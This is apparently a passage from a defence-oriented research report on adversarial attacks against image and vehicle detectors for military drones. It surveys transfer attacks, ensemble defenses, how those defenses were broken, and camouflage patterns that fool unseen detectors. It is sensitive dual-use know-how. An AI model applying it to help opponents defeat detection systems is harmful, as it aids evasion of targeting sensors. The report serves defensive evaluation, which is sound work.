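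Liu, Chen and colleagues also improved the attack on defended models by adding undefended surrogates. The gain was more than 20 percent against adversarially trained models and more than 30 percent against DiffPure, which cleans each picture with an image-generating model before classification. A similar attack built on a group of image encoders worked more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-4o, a commercial model whose parameters were secret.

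Surrogates' gradients point in different directions, so they can cancel out when an attack averages many of them. With about 30 surrogates, the average gradient shrank toward zero under the common attack methods, so the attack stopped making progress. Defenders hope to cause this cancellation by making models differ. Liu, Chen and colleagues avoided it with methods that bring the surrogates' gradients closer together.

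This result probably exaggerates what an opponent could do to military models. All 64 surrogates and all seven targets were trained on ImageNet, and anybody can download such models. An opponent who wants 64 surrogates that recognize armored vehicles in drone video would have to train most of them himself, on images he may not have.

An opponent who captures a hardened drone but cannot extract its software could still query it to improve a transfer attack. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attack that builds an altered picture on a group of surrogates, queries the target, and uses the answer to adjust each surrogate's weight. The attack succeeded more often as the group grew from 4 to 10 to 20 surrogates. With 10, it made a DenseNet-121 give the chosen wrong answer 98 percent of the time.

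### Different training data

The largest reported benefit from varying the training comes from *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning Against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2025), which compared two kinds of ensembles of three, five or seven models. Every member of an ordinary ensemble trained on all of CIFAR-10, while each member of what the paper calls a distributed ensemble trained on a separate part of the dataset and chose its own learning rate and other training settings. The attacker crafted images using several surrogate models at once and could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a 255-point scale.

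The ordinary groups had an average robust accuracy of 31 to 37 percent, while the distributed groups had 60 to 77 percent. On unaltered pictures, however, distributed groups of seven were right only 79 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for ordinary groups of seven.

Andreina and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each factor contributed to the result. Members tuning their own settings accounted for 34.5 points, and each additional member accounted for 2.9 points. Varying the architecture added 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

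The figure for tuning is hard to interpret. Every group that tuned its own settings also trained on separate slices of data, and no ordinary group did, so the 34.5 points reflect both changes together. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the same regression gave tuning only 0.3 points, again indistinguishable from zero. The attacks hardly worked there on any group, so there was little to improve. The paper also defines robust accuracy unusually, counting every picture on which the attack failed to change the group's answer, even if that answer was wrong. This is how one distributed group could have a clean accuracy of 79 percent and a robust accuracy of 80 percent under one attack. With the usual definition, the gain from separate data would be smaller.

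Andreina and colleagues mixed only convolutional networks, so their finding about architecture does not necessarily contradict the 2021 measurements. Mahmood and colleagues had also found that attacks transfer easily between ordinary convolutional networks of similar design. The regression does not show whether mixing in transformers would have helped.

A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) proposes eight cases, one for each combination of whether the attacker and defender share a data source, an architecture, and a class balance in the training set. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies four of these cases to programs that detect faked images of people. In RAND's small CIFAR-10 experiment, which had a similar structure, knowing only the data helped an attacker about as much as knowing only the design.

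### A shared pretrained base

Variants that developers build from published models may share the images used in an initial stage of training, called pretraining, or the parameters that pretraining produced.

Shared pretraining data alone does not seem to guarantee high transfer. The transformers and Big Transfer networks that Mahmood and colleagues tested were all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, attacks crafted on the Big Transfer networks fooled the three pure transformers only 5 to 20 percent of the time. Attacks crafted on these transformers fooled the Big Transfer networks 43 to 62 percent of the time and the ordinary ResNets 13 to 20 percent of the time. Shared pretraining data may explain part of the difference between the Big Transfer networks and the ResNets, although these two kinds of convolutional network differ in other ways too.

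Attacks seem to transfer especially well between models that start from the same parameters. Mahmood and colleagues trained each design twice, but repeating the pretraining of the transformers and Big Transfer networks would have taken a great deal of computation, so both copies probably started from the same published parameters. On CIFAR-100, attacks on one copy of these models fooled the other 94 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 71 to 79 percent for ResNets. Starting from the same parameters may account for much of the difference, but the models also differ in design, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

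In the most direct test, by Hsu and colleagues, most of the damage carried over among ten animal classifiers that shared one pretrained network. None of this evidence shows how high transfer would be between variants that developers fine-tune from one base for a real detection task. But it suggests that an army should start its variants from different published models from more than one family before it spends money on varying the later training.

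### A different sensor

Models trained on different kinds of light might fail on different patterns. Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, using VEDAI, a public dataset of aerial photographs with nine classes of vehicle. They trained six copies of a small network, MobileNetV2, one each on full-color, gray, red, green, blue and infrared versions of the pictures. Accuracy on new pictures ranged from 74 percent for infrared to 80 percent for green.

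Kalin and colleagues built six standard attacks on models trained on one channel at a time and tested them on models trained on the others. The infrared model withstood the two simplest attacks, which take a single step along the gradient, regardless of which other channel the attacker's model used. Switching to a model trained on a different channel was not enough to stop the remaining four, and the paper left further measures to later work. It states no perturbation budget, so its results cannot be compared with transfer rates from other studies.

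The experiment may understate the value of a different sensor, because the attack program could change any pixel in the infrared images directly. A real opponent would have to change the truck itself. Paint that fools a color camera may not change the heat that an infrared camera records, so a pattern that fools both has to satisfy two physical constraints at once. Kalin and colleagues expect a vehicle draped in an adversarial pattern to keep a recognizable heat signature, but they did not test one. In their experiment, the infrared model was only three points less accurate than the full-color model.

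### One painted vehicle and many detectors

A drone's detector must find each vehicle in a scene and then classify it, which is harder than classifying a whole picture. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a single camouflage pattern for a car on a range of detectors. The pattern could change only the car's painted surface. They rendered the car in CARLA, a driving simulator, at distances of 5 to 40 meters and from every side, and built the pattern on four surrogate detectors. They counted an attack as successful when it pushed a detector's confidence in the car below 50 percent.

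The pattern succeeded 77 percent of the time on the four surrogates, 82 percent on other convolutional detectors and 80 percent on transformers that were not used to design it. Being unknown to the attacker gave these detectors no protection on average. When the researchers wrapped a 1:18 scale model of the car in printed film and recorded it on video, the rates fell by 9 to 11 points, to 66 percent for the surrogates, 73 percent for the other convolutional detectors and 71 percent for the transformers.

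Averages hide differences between individual models. In a further test, Liu, Wang and colleagues built one pattern on two detectors, Swin-T and YOLOv3, and another on Swin-T and KNet, a segmentation model that labels each pixel of a picture as vehicle, road, sky and so on. The table gives scores out of 100, using average precision for the detectors and, for the segmentation models, the overlap between the area they mark as vehicle and the true area.

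| Model | Task | Unpainted car | Pattern built on Swin-T and YOLOv3 | Pattern built on Swin-T and KNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Detection | 94 | 41 | 47 |
| Dino-C | Detection | 81 | 17 | 24 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Detection | 90 | 22 | 29 |
| KNet | Segmentation | 84 | 71 | 38 |
| SAN | Segmentation | 84 | 80 | 63 |
| MaskFormer | Segmentation | 85 | 55 | 27 |

The pattern built on two detectors lowered the scores of Dino-C and Cascade R-CNN, which the attacker had not used, even more than that of Swin-T. But it took only 4 points off SAN, a segmentation model, and 30 off MaskFormer. A drone that checks its detector against a segmentation model may therefore be harder to fool than one with two detectors. The advantage shrinks if the attacker guesses that the drone carries a segmentation model. A pattern built partly on KNet, another such model, took 21 points off SAN and 58 off MaskFormer,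 though SAN still scored 63. Models that estimate distance from a single image also resisted a pattern built only on detectors, but they made much larger errors when the attacker had included a distance model.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how alike two detectors are by the cosine between the detectors' gradients on a sample of pictures, as in the theory of gradient alignment. Similarity did not always follow architecture family. Swin-T is a transformer, yet its gradients were closer to those of the convolutional detectors in the pool than YOLOv3's were, even though YOLOv3 is convolutional. A pattern built on Swin-T alone also transferred better to the convolutional detectors than one built on YOLOv3 alone. Neither single-surrogate pattern worked well on ConvNeXt or RTMDet. Attacks transferred better when the number of surrogates rose from two to four, but adding RTMDet as a fifth hardly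 helped, because its gradients lay within the range that the other four already covered.

An army could use the same measure to choose its variants, comparing their gradients before fielding them. This would be better than assuming that a transformer and a convolutional network must differ. But low similarity is weak protection against an opponent who has several of the variants. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose their four surrogates because they were the least alike in the pool, and one pattern still fooled those four 77 percent of the time.

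### Distance, weather and video

A car in a simulator is closer to military use than a CIFAR picture, but the simulation lacks several conditions of a real flight, most clearly long viewing distances. The simulated camera was never more than 40 meters from the car, and the patterns in RAND's Jeep test failed beyond about 30 meters. We can infer little from such short distances about a drone that first picks out a vehicle from several hundred meters away.

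Earlier camouflage patterns in the comparison worked best from the front, the rear and above, and much less well from the side at ground level. The new pattern lost less of its effect from the side. So a drone looking down from a steep angle would be easier to fool than a ground vehicle looking across a field, if the camera is close enough to resolve the pattern. The simulated scenes were sunny or overcast, at noon, dawn or dusk, and had no fog, rain, snow or dust on the paint.

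Video helps the defender by giving the detector many chances to find the car. If an attack succeeds on 73 percent of pictures, the detector still finds the car in 27 percent, or about eight frames each second at 30 frames per second. Those eight may be enough if the drone's software keeps following an object once it has found it. But as with RAND's calculation for video, the detections could bunch together and leave the car unseen for long stretches at a bad angle. A rate averaged over separate pictures does not show whether detections are bunched together or spread out.

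None of these experiments used radar or satellite images, or a model in military service. Their conditions made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in the field, and harder in others. In the digital attacks the opponent controlled every pixel, which he could not do outdoors, and because the models were public, he had surrogates closer to the target than he could easily obtain for a classified model. But the camouflage test limited him to four surrogates and a driving simulator, whereas an army with years to prepare could collect captured hardware and film its own vehicles from the air.

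## Ensembles that vote, and how they were broken

A drone that carries several models can combine their answers, so that a pattern has to fool most of them before the drone makes a mistake. Such ensembles are usually more accurate on ordinary pictures, and researchers have published many methods for making them resist attack as well. Several of the best-known defenses did much worse when other researchers tested them with stronger attacks. One of them, DVERGE, held up when a second team repeated its tests, but it failed against an opponent who attacked all its members together.

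### What a vote can add

Suppose the drone carries three models and takes the majority answer. Suppose also that an attack fools each model on 20 percent of pictures, and that the models fail independently, so the failure of one makes failure of the others neither more nor less likely. If p is the chance that the attack fools one model, the chance that it fools at least two of the three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

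For p = 0.2, this is 0.096 + 0.008, or 10.4 percent, so the vote roughly halves the attacker's success rate. With five models, the rate falls to 5.8 percent.

If the three models always fail on the same pictures, the vote fails 20 percent of the time and the two extra models add nothing. Real ensembles fall somewhere between this case and fully independent failures. Suppose each model fails on 20 percent of pictures, including 15 percent that carry a pattern that fools all three, and the models fail independently on the rest. The vote then fails on 15.8 percent of pictures, and adding more models fooled by the same pattern could not bring that below 15 percent.

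If models fail independently, voting makes an attack more successful once it fools each model more than half the time. An attack that fools each model on 60 percent of pictures defeats the vote on 65 percent.

Many ensembles average their members' probabilities instead of counting votes, so one very confident member can outweigh the others. Suppose two models give "truck" 60 percent and "tractor" 40 percent, while a third, under attack, gives "tractor" 99 percent. The average for "tractor" is about 60 percent, so the ensemble answers "tractor" even though two of its three members were right.

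Software engineers ran into shared failures long before anyone attacked neural networks. One way to make a critical program reliable is to have separate teams write several versions and let the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a simplified antimissile program that judged from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions almost never failed, but students who had worked separately made mistakes on the same hard cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

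Those inputs were random, but an attacker searches for inputs on which the ensemble's members fail together, so shared failures matter much more under attack.

### Training the members to disagree

Ordinary training makes each member accurate by reducing its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right class for each training picture. The four best-known methods for building a diverse ensemble each add a term to this loss or replace it, so that the members also differ.

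Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, reasoned that accurate members cannot disagree about the right answer, but can disagree about the wrong ones. They called their method adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. On CIFAR-10, each member divides its probability among ten classes. For a picture of a truck, ADP sets aside the probability for "truck" and treats the other nine numbers as an arrow in nine-dimensional space, scaled to length 1. Three members give three arrows, and the diversity D is the square of the volume they span:

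D = det(MᵀM)

where the arrows are the columns of the table of numbers M. D is 1 if the arrows are all perpendicular and 0 if two of them coincide. Training then minimizes

(sum of the members' cross-entropies) − αH − β log D

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which grows as the ensemble spreads its probability more evenly. Pang and colleagues set α to 2 and β to 0.5. They proved that the diversity term does nothing without the entropy term, because each member would then do best by giving "truck" a probability of 1, leaving nothing for the wrong classes.

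With three members and nine wrong classes, the ideal solution gives each member three different wrong classes. For a picture of a truck, one member might give its leftover probability to automobile, ship and airplane, another to frog, cat and deer, and the last to bird, dog and horse. If an attacker then pushed the answer toward "ship", only one member would already give that class any probability. In the experiments, each member became slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.8 to 6.6 percent.

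The method of Kariyappa and Qureshi works on gradients instead of answers. They wanted to lower the coherence, the highest cosine between any two members' gradients. But the highest value depends on one pair at a time, which makes training slow, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation called the gradient alignment loss, or GAL:

GAL = log Σ e^(cos(gₐ, g_b))

The sum runs over every pair of members a and b, with gradients gₐ and g_b. For three members, GAL is 2.1 if all the gradients point the same way and 1.1 if they are perpendicular. Training minimizes the members' average cross-entropy plus λ times GAL, with λ = 0.5. Most networks set negative signals to zero, which fills the gradients with zeros and makes the penalty less effective, so Kariyappa and Qureshi had to change theirs to let a small part of each negative signal through.

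Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, trained each member against the others' weaknesses. Take a picture x of a truck and an unrelated picture xₛ of a frog. For one member, j, the method finds the picture z that minimizes

‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of xₛ

where fⱼ(z) is the output of one of the member's internal layers. The result still looks like a frog to a person, but that layer responds to it much as it does to the truck. The altered picture therefore captures a pattern that member j uses to recognize trucks and that a small change can fake. Every other member then trains to answer "frog" on it, which discourages them from relying on the same pattern. The members take turns, and the method picks a new layer at random in each pass through the data.

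Yang and colleagues first considered maximizing each member's error on the fake truck, but that error has no upper limit, so training might never settle. Instead, teaching each member to classify the altered frog correctly gives training a definite target.

DVERGE resembles adversarial training, except that each member learns to resist attacks made against the other members, not against itself. A member can therefore keep using fragile patterns, as long as the others don't use the same ones. This helps accuracy on ordinary pictures, which was 91 percent for ensembles of three trained with DVERGE and 77 percent for those trained with adversarial training.

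The last method, transferability reduced smooth training, addresses a weakness in GAL. *TRS* (2021) points out that two models' gradients can be perpendicular almost everywhere while their decision boundaries run close together. The gradient can also change direction within a small distance, so perpendicular gradients at a training picture guarantee little about a picture an attacker has slightly altered. The method therefore also enforces smoothness, a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved.

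They proved an upper limit on the chance P that an attack with a chosen wrong answer succeeds on both of two models:

P ≤ (e₁ + e₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

Here e₁ and e₂ are the models' average losses on ordinary pictures, and m is the smallest loss either model has on any ordinary picture, measured against the attacker's chosen answer. B is the greatest length of either gradient, S is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any picture, and ε is the maximum overall length of the change. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

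The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which also measures how well an attacker does by moving halfway between them. Making aligned gradients perpendicular reduces the bracket from 2 to 1.71, about 15 percent, while halving B halves the whole term. For example, suppose e₁ and e₂ are 0.1, m is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.2. The limit is 11 percent for aligned gradients and 9.6 percent for perpendicular ones, but 7.1 percent if the gradients stay aligned and become half as long. The theorem therefore supports flattening the models more strongly than turning their gradients apart.

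The TRS loss does both. To the members' average cross-entropy it adds, for every pair of members,

λₐ |cos(g₁, g₂)| + λ_b max(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖)

where λₐ and λ_b set the weight of each part. The method looks for the maximum over all pictures within a small distance of the training picture, so the gradients must stay short throughout that neighborhood. Taking the absolute value of the cosine makes perpendicular gradients the goal, since members with opposite gradients would contradict each other.

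### Weak tests

Yang and colleagues compared the methods by building attacks on one member of a three-member ensemble and testing them on the others. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 8 brightness steps out of 255. In the DVERGE ensemble, only 3 to 6 percent of the pictures that fooled one member also fooled another. In the ADP ensemble, 60 to 70 percent did. In the GAL ensemble, two of the three members were so alike that more than 80 percent of attacks transferred between them. ADP and GAL had both made their members differ by their own measures, but those differences did not stop attacks from transferring.

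Yet ADP had looked strong when Pang and colleagues attacked it. Under their white-box attack with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5 out of 255), its accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 23 percent for an ordinary ensemble. At twice that budget, the figures were 30 and 7 percent.

The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts from its original value can reach its limit only if it moves in the same direction at every step. If it moves the other way on two steps, it ends at 60 percent of its limit. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 50 steps, each a fifth of the budget, from five random starting points. Robust accuracy fell to 9 percent at the smaller budget and 0.4 percent at the larger.

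ADP was also one of the 13 defenses that, as Hoffman noted, a single group defeated in early 2020. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Madry also broke two other ensembles, one whose members stored their numbers at different levels of precision and one made of many yes-or-no classifiers. The inventors of the 13 defenses had generally tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy defeated all 13, and concluded that an adaptive attack has to be designed by hand for each defense. Researchers now expect a new defense to meet this standard.

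The table gives the TRS paper's measurements of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for several diverse ensembles under weak and strong attacks. "Gradients only" is TRS without the smoothness penalty.

| White-box attack | Budget | ADP | GAL | DVERGE | Gradients only | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.02 | 58.8 | 19.2 | 63.8 | 56.1 | 44.2 |
| 50 steps | 0.01 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 50.5 |
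| 50 steps | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 15.1 |

The one-step result for ADP is close to the 62 percent that Pang and colleagues reported for the same kind of attack, so their measurement was sound, but an informed opponent would not use that attack. The danger of relying on a one-step test is clearest in the version with gradients only, which has a robust accuracy of 56 percent against the one-step attack but is fooled every time by a 50-step attack. Hiding useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness is called gradient masking.

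The weakness in GAL's evaluation was that Kariyappa and Qureshi tested it only against transfer attacks, the only kind they claimed it resists. Their attacker knew the training data and the network design, and built attacks on an ordinary ensemble of five networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.03 (about 8 out of 255), the most successful of five attacks left GAL with 50 percent robust accuracy, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary ensemble.

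Yang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on GAL ensembles of five, counting a picture as correct only if the ensemble got all 30 altered versions right. Robust accuracy was 33 percent against ordinary surrogates, 9 percent when the attacker trained the surrogates with GAL too, and 0.5 percent when the attacker had the ensemble itself. Because GAL is public, an attacker can train surrogates with it, so 9 percent is a fairer estimate than 33. DVERGE's robust accuracy also fell in this test, from 55 to 27 percent.

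In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that makes a single network act as an ensemble. It feeds the network the same picture at several resolutions, with random noise, and combines the predictions of the network's internal layers. The defense seemed to withstand several strong attacks without adversarial training. Within months, a group that again included Carlini and Tramèr found that the noise and the rule for combining predictions were masking the gradients. Using standard techniques to recover a usable gradient, and changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, they cut the defense's robust accuracy from 62 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 to less than 15 percent on both.

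One sign of a weak test is that accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps, which means the attack was stopped too early. When Yang and colleagues raised the number of steps against DVERGE from 50 to 1,000, accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points. Another sign is that a transfer attack does better than a white-box attack, since an attacker who has the parameters can do everything that one without them can. At the same budget, an ADP ensemble of eight had a robust accuracy of 4.9 percent under the white-box attack and only 0.4 percent under the transfer attack. Yang and colleagues noted that this suggests ADP masks its gradients, in which case even their low white-box figures overstate its robustness.

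A test can also be too narrow in the kind of change it allows. All the budgets above limit the largest change to any one pixel. The TRS paper reports results for an attack that sets no such limit and favors changing a few pixels a great deal. On CIFAR-10, the weaker setting of this attack reduced robust accuracy to 12 percent for TRS and 0.2 percent for DVERGE, and the stronger setting reduced both to about zero. Part of the drop may come from larger changes to the pictures, because the attack has no fixed budget and instead balances the size of the change against its effect. The test is still relevant, because a patch of paint on a truck also changes a few pixels a great deal.

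### Attacks on every member at once

DVERGE's white-box results held up when a second group measured them, so a weak test does not explain them. At the two smaller budgets, Yang and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 37.4 and 10.2 percent for a three-member ensemble, and the TRS paper later reported 37.1 and 10.5 percent. Attacks also rarely transferred between the members, which should have made a majority vote hard to defeat. If an attack fools the member it was built on and has an independent 5 percent chance of fooling each of the other two, it defeats the majority only about 10 percent of the time. But when Yang and colleagues attacked the members' combined output with the same budget they had used to measure transfer, the ensemble classified only 2.2 percent of pictures correctly.

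The 5 percent is the share of attacks aimed at one member that happen to fool another. It doesn't show whether a different change could fool both, and an attacker with access to all the members can search for one directly by following the gradient of their combined error. Even if the gradients of n members are all perpendicular, an attacker with √n times the budget can do as much damage to each member as a separate attack would at the original budget.

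DVERGE roughly follows this rule, under which eight members should withstand about 1.6 times the budget that three can. Three members had a robust accuracy of 37 percent at a budget of 0.01, so eight should have about the same at 0.016. Yang and colleagues measured 57 percent for eight members at 0.01 and 26 percent at 0.02, and linear interpolation gives 38 percent at 0.016. The close match may be luck, but the measurements show that extra members help slowly. If the rule holds, a drone would need twelve models to withstand twice the budget that three can.

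Adding members also makes it harder to keep attacks from transferring between them. Yang and colleagues trained five members with the setting that had worked best for three. In one pair, 79 percent of the attacks on one member also fooled the other, and 48 percent transferred in the opposite direction. A gentler setting kept the transfer rates lower.

Simpler combinations had already failed for the same reason. In 2017 Warren He and colleagues studied three defenses that each combined several weaker ones, such as a group of specialist classifiers or a set of three detectors that look for signs of tampering. They found that the parts did not cover each other's gaps as the builders had hoped. An attacker who knew about the whole combination could defeat it with small changes to the picture, just as he could defeat each part. He could include every part in his search, and he needed to find only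 one picture that got past them all.

An attacker may be able to break an ensemble by attacking only one member. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) examined an ensemble design that trains each member on pictures transformed in a different way, chosen from 72 options. Its inventors had reported that it withstood attackers with full knowledge of the ensemble. Liao and colleagues first looked at members trained on pictures that had been shifted, flipped or rotated. Because these changes can be reversed, an attacker can carry an alteration made to the transformed picture back to the original. Attacks transferred between such members 60 percent of the time on average, and attacks built on one member cut the whole ensemble's accuracy to 33 percent on average. An attacker can find the best member to attack by comparing how well attacks on each one transfer,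 using about 100 pictures.

Two other attacks did little harm when Liao and colleagues built them on one member, but became much more effective when they combined the changes calculated for every member. One cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 70 percent and the other to about 20 percent. When the transformations could not be reversed, such as blurring or compression, accuracy under attack stayed at around 50 percent whichever voting rule the ensemble used, and adding more such members did not raise it. Liao and colleagues concluded that most of the remaining protection came from the transformations, not the vote.

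An ensemble becomes easier to attack as the opponent obtains more of its members. Chen and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning*, built an ensemble of six ResNet-20 networks and attacked it with smaller ensembles drawn from the same six. The attacks worked better when the two ensembles shared more members, and each additional shared member tended to help more than the last. Using published models in an ensemble therefore carries a risk, because an opponent who identifies some of them can obtain them.

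The value of an ensemble therefore depends heavily on what the attacker has access to. Yang and colleagues tested DVERGE's eight-member ensemble at a budget of about 8 out of 255. Against attacks built on ordinary ensembles, its robust accuracy was 65 percent, while ordinary ensembles scored zero. Accuracy fell to 32 percent when the attacker trained his surrogates with DVERGE, and to 11 percent when he had the members themselves. An attacker who recovers a drone and extracts its software has all the members, and can attack every drone that carries the same eight models. Hardware hardened against extraction protects a voting ensemble more than any of these training methods does.

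### Ensembles of hardened members

None of the four methods leaves a voting ensemble with much resistance to a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training does better. Yang and colleagues trained ensembles on images altered to fool all the members together, and these had a white-box robust accuracy of about 48 percent at that budget, though their accuracy on unaltered images fell to between 77 and 79 percent. Going from three members to eight added less than one point of robust accuracy, so nearly all the protection came from the adversarial training rather than the vote.

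Adding DVERGE to adversarial training in an eight-member ensemble raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 79 to 85 percent and robust accuracy under transfer attacks from 75 to 77 percent. White-box robust accuracy fell from 49 to 41 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute these changes to the networks' limited capacity. The more capacity a network uses for patterns that an attacker can't easily reverse, the less it has left for varied fragile patterns, which help accuracy. The combination may suit a developer who expects transfer attacks, but not one who expects opponents to capture the software.

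In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, tried to make the members of a hardened ensemble help each other. In their method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training, each member trains on pictures altered to fool the whole ensemble, but some pictures count for more than others. Suppose the ensemble has members a, b and c. If b gets an altered picture right and c gets it wrong, a decides the vote. When a trains, the method therefore multiplies part of its loss by

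e^(μ |h_b − h_c|)

where h_b and h_c are the probabilities that b and c give to the right class. If b gives 90 percent and c gives 10 percent, and μ is 5, that part counts 55 times as much as it would if b and c agreed. The part in question is the squared difference between a's outputs for the altered and the original picture, so a learns above all to keep its answer steady on pictures where its vote decides. A similar term with its own setting, λ, does the same for ordinary pictures on which b and c disagree.

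Li and colleagues tested the method with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They also applied adversarial training to the older diversity methods. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, in percent, with an ordinary 20-step attack for comparison.

| Ensemble | Ordinary pictures | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
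| GAL | 79.6 | 42.6 | 34.7 |
| TRS | 80.4 | 45.7 | 39.1 |
| DVERGE | 85.4 | 48.7 | 44.3 |
| Collaborative, λ = 5 and μ = 1 | 89.1 | 52.1 | 46.7 |
| Collaborative, λ = 1 and μ = 5 | 85.7 | 59.3 | 51.8 |

With adversarial training, even ADP and GAL classify more than a third of attacked images correctly. Without it, the TRS paper reported less than 1 percent for both, even at a smaller attack budget. The 20-step attack still overstates the robustness of some methods. ADP scores slightly higher than TRS under that attack but three points lower under AutoAttack.

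The collaborative method did best of all the ensembles Li and colleagues compared. Adding its extra loss to older methods also helped, raising GAL's accuracy under AutoAttack from 35 to 44 percent. But they compared only ensembles, so the results don't show how well a single hardened model of similar total size would have done. AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that no fixed recipe defeats every defense, so an attack designed for the collaborative method might fool it more often. Even without one, the strongest version misclassified nearly half the altered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 72 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

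## Choosing a model at random for each input

A drone that carries several models can pick one at random for each picture and report that model's output, instead of running them all. An opponent may know every model on board, but he can't know which one the drone will use on a picture of his truck.

If each model is equally likely to be chosen, the share of pictures on which a pattern built for one of them works equals the share of drones it would fool in a fleet split equally among the models. With ten models, that share is 28 percent at a transfer rate of 20 percent and 91 percent at a transfer rate of 90 percent.

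Random choice needs less computing than a vote, because only one model processes each picture. A vote usually improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, but random choice does not. The pool's accuracy on these pictures is the average of its models' accuracies, weighted by how often the drone draws each one, so a weak model lowers it.

### Setting the odds

The drone need not draw every model equally often. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) treats the choice of odds as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first by fixing the odds. The attacker, who can work out the odds by watching the system for long enough, then picks the attack that works best against them. The defender should choose the odds that minimize the damage from the worst attack.

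In this example, the pool has two models, and the attacker has two attacks, A and B, and later a third, C. The table shows how often each attack fools each model, in percent.

| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If the drone always used model 1, the attacker would choose attack A and succeed 90 percent of the time. If it always used model 2, he would choose attack B and succeed 80 percent of the time, so model 2 is the better fixed model. If the drone instead picks between the models at random with equal probability, each attack succeeds 55 percent of the time. No other odds do better against these two attacks. If q is the probability of picking model 1, attack A succeeds 20 + 70q percent of the time and attack B succeeds 80 − 50q percent of the time, so raising q above one half helps attack A and lowering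 it helps attack B.

Attack C removes most of this gain. It fools each model 75 percent of the time, so it works equally well whatever the odds of choosing each one, and the worst case rises from 55 to 75 percent. Random choice is then only 5 points better than always using model 2. Attack C has this effect because it transfers between the models, and it did not need to be better than A or B against any single model.

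Even without attack C, random choice offers limited protection. In a pool of n models, the drone must draw at least one model with a probability of 1/n or more, and the attacker can target that model. White-box attacks often fool an undefended model every time. If this is true of every model in a pool of five, the attacker can fool the pool at least 20 percent of the time, even if the models share no weaknesses.

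Sengupta and colleagues first tried the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a convolutional network, a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers), and a recurrent network, which processes the picture as a sequence. They built a one-step attack on each, with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage of attacked digits that each network misclassified. The last two columns follow from the first three.

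| Attack built on | Convolutional | Perceptron | Recurrent | Even odds | MTDeep's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 88.4 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Perceptron | 52.5 | 98.0 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| Recurrent | 25.4 | 61.9 | 90.4 | 59.2 | 70.8 |

MTDeep chose the convolutional network 27 percent of the time, the perceptron 6 percent and the recurrent network 67 percent. At these odds all three attacks are equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by learning the odds. The system still misclassifies 71 percent of attacked digits, compared with worst cases of 88 percent for the best single network and 76 percent for choosing among the three with equal probability.

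The second test used six ImageNet networks and universal perturbations, which are single patterns that make a network misclassify most images they are added to. Each perturbation could change a pixel by at most 10 brightness steps. Under the worst attack, the best single network classified 22 percent of images correctly, while MTDeep's pool classified 42 percent correctly. The pool used only four of the six networks. Judging from the networks' separate scores, it would classify about 92 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single network, a ResNet-152.

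To express how much a pool can gain from switching, Sengupta and colleagues defined its differential immunity. For each attack, take the highest and the lowest percentage of inputs on which it fools a model in the pool, and compute

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1)

The pool's differential immunity is the smallest of these values over all attacks. It is close to 1 if every attack works on some models and fails on others, and close to 0 if some attack works about equally well on all of them. The ImageNet networks scored only 0.34, and the digit networks only 0.29 even though they were of three different kinds. Attack C in the two-model example would score 0.01.

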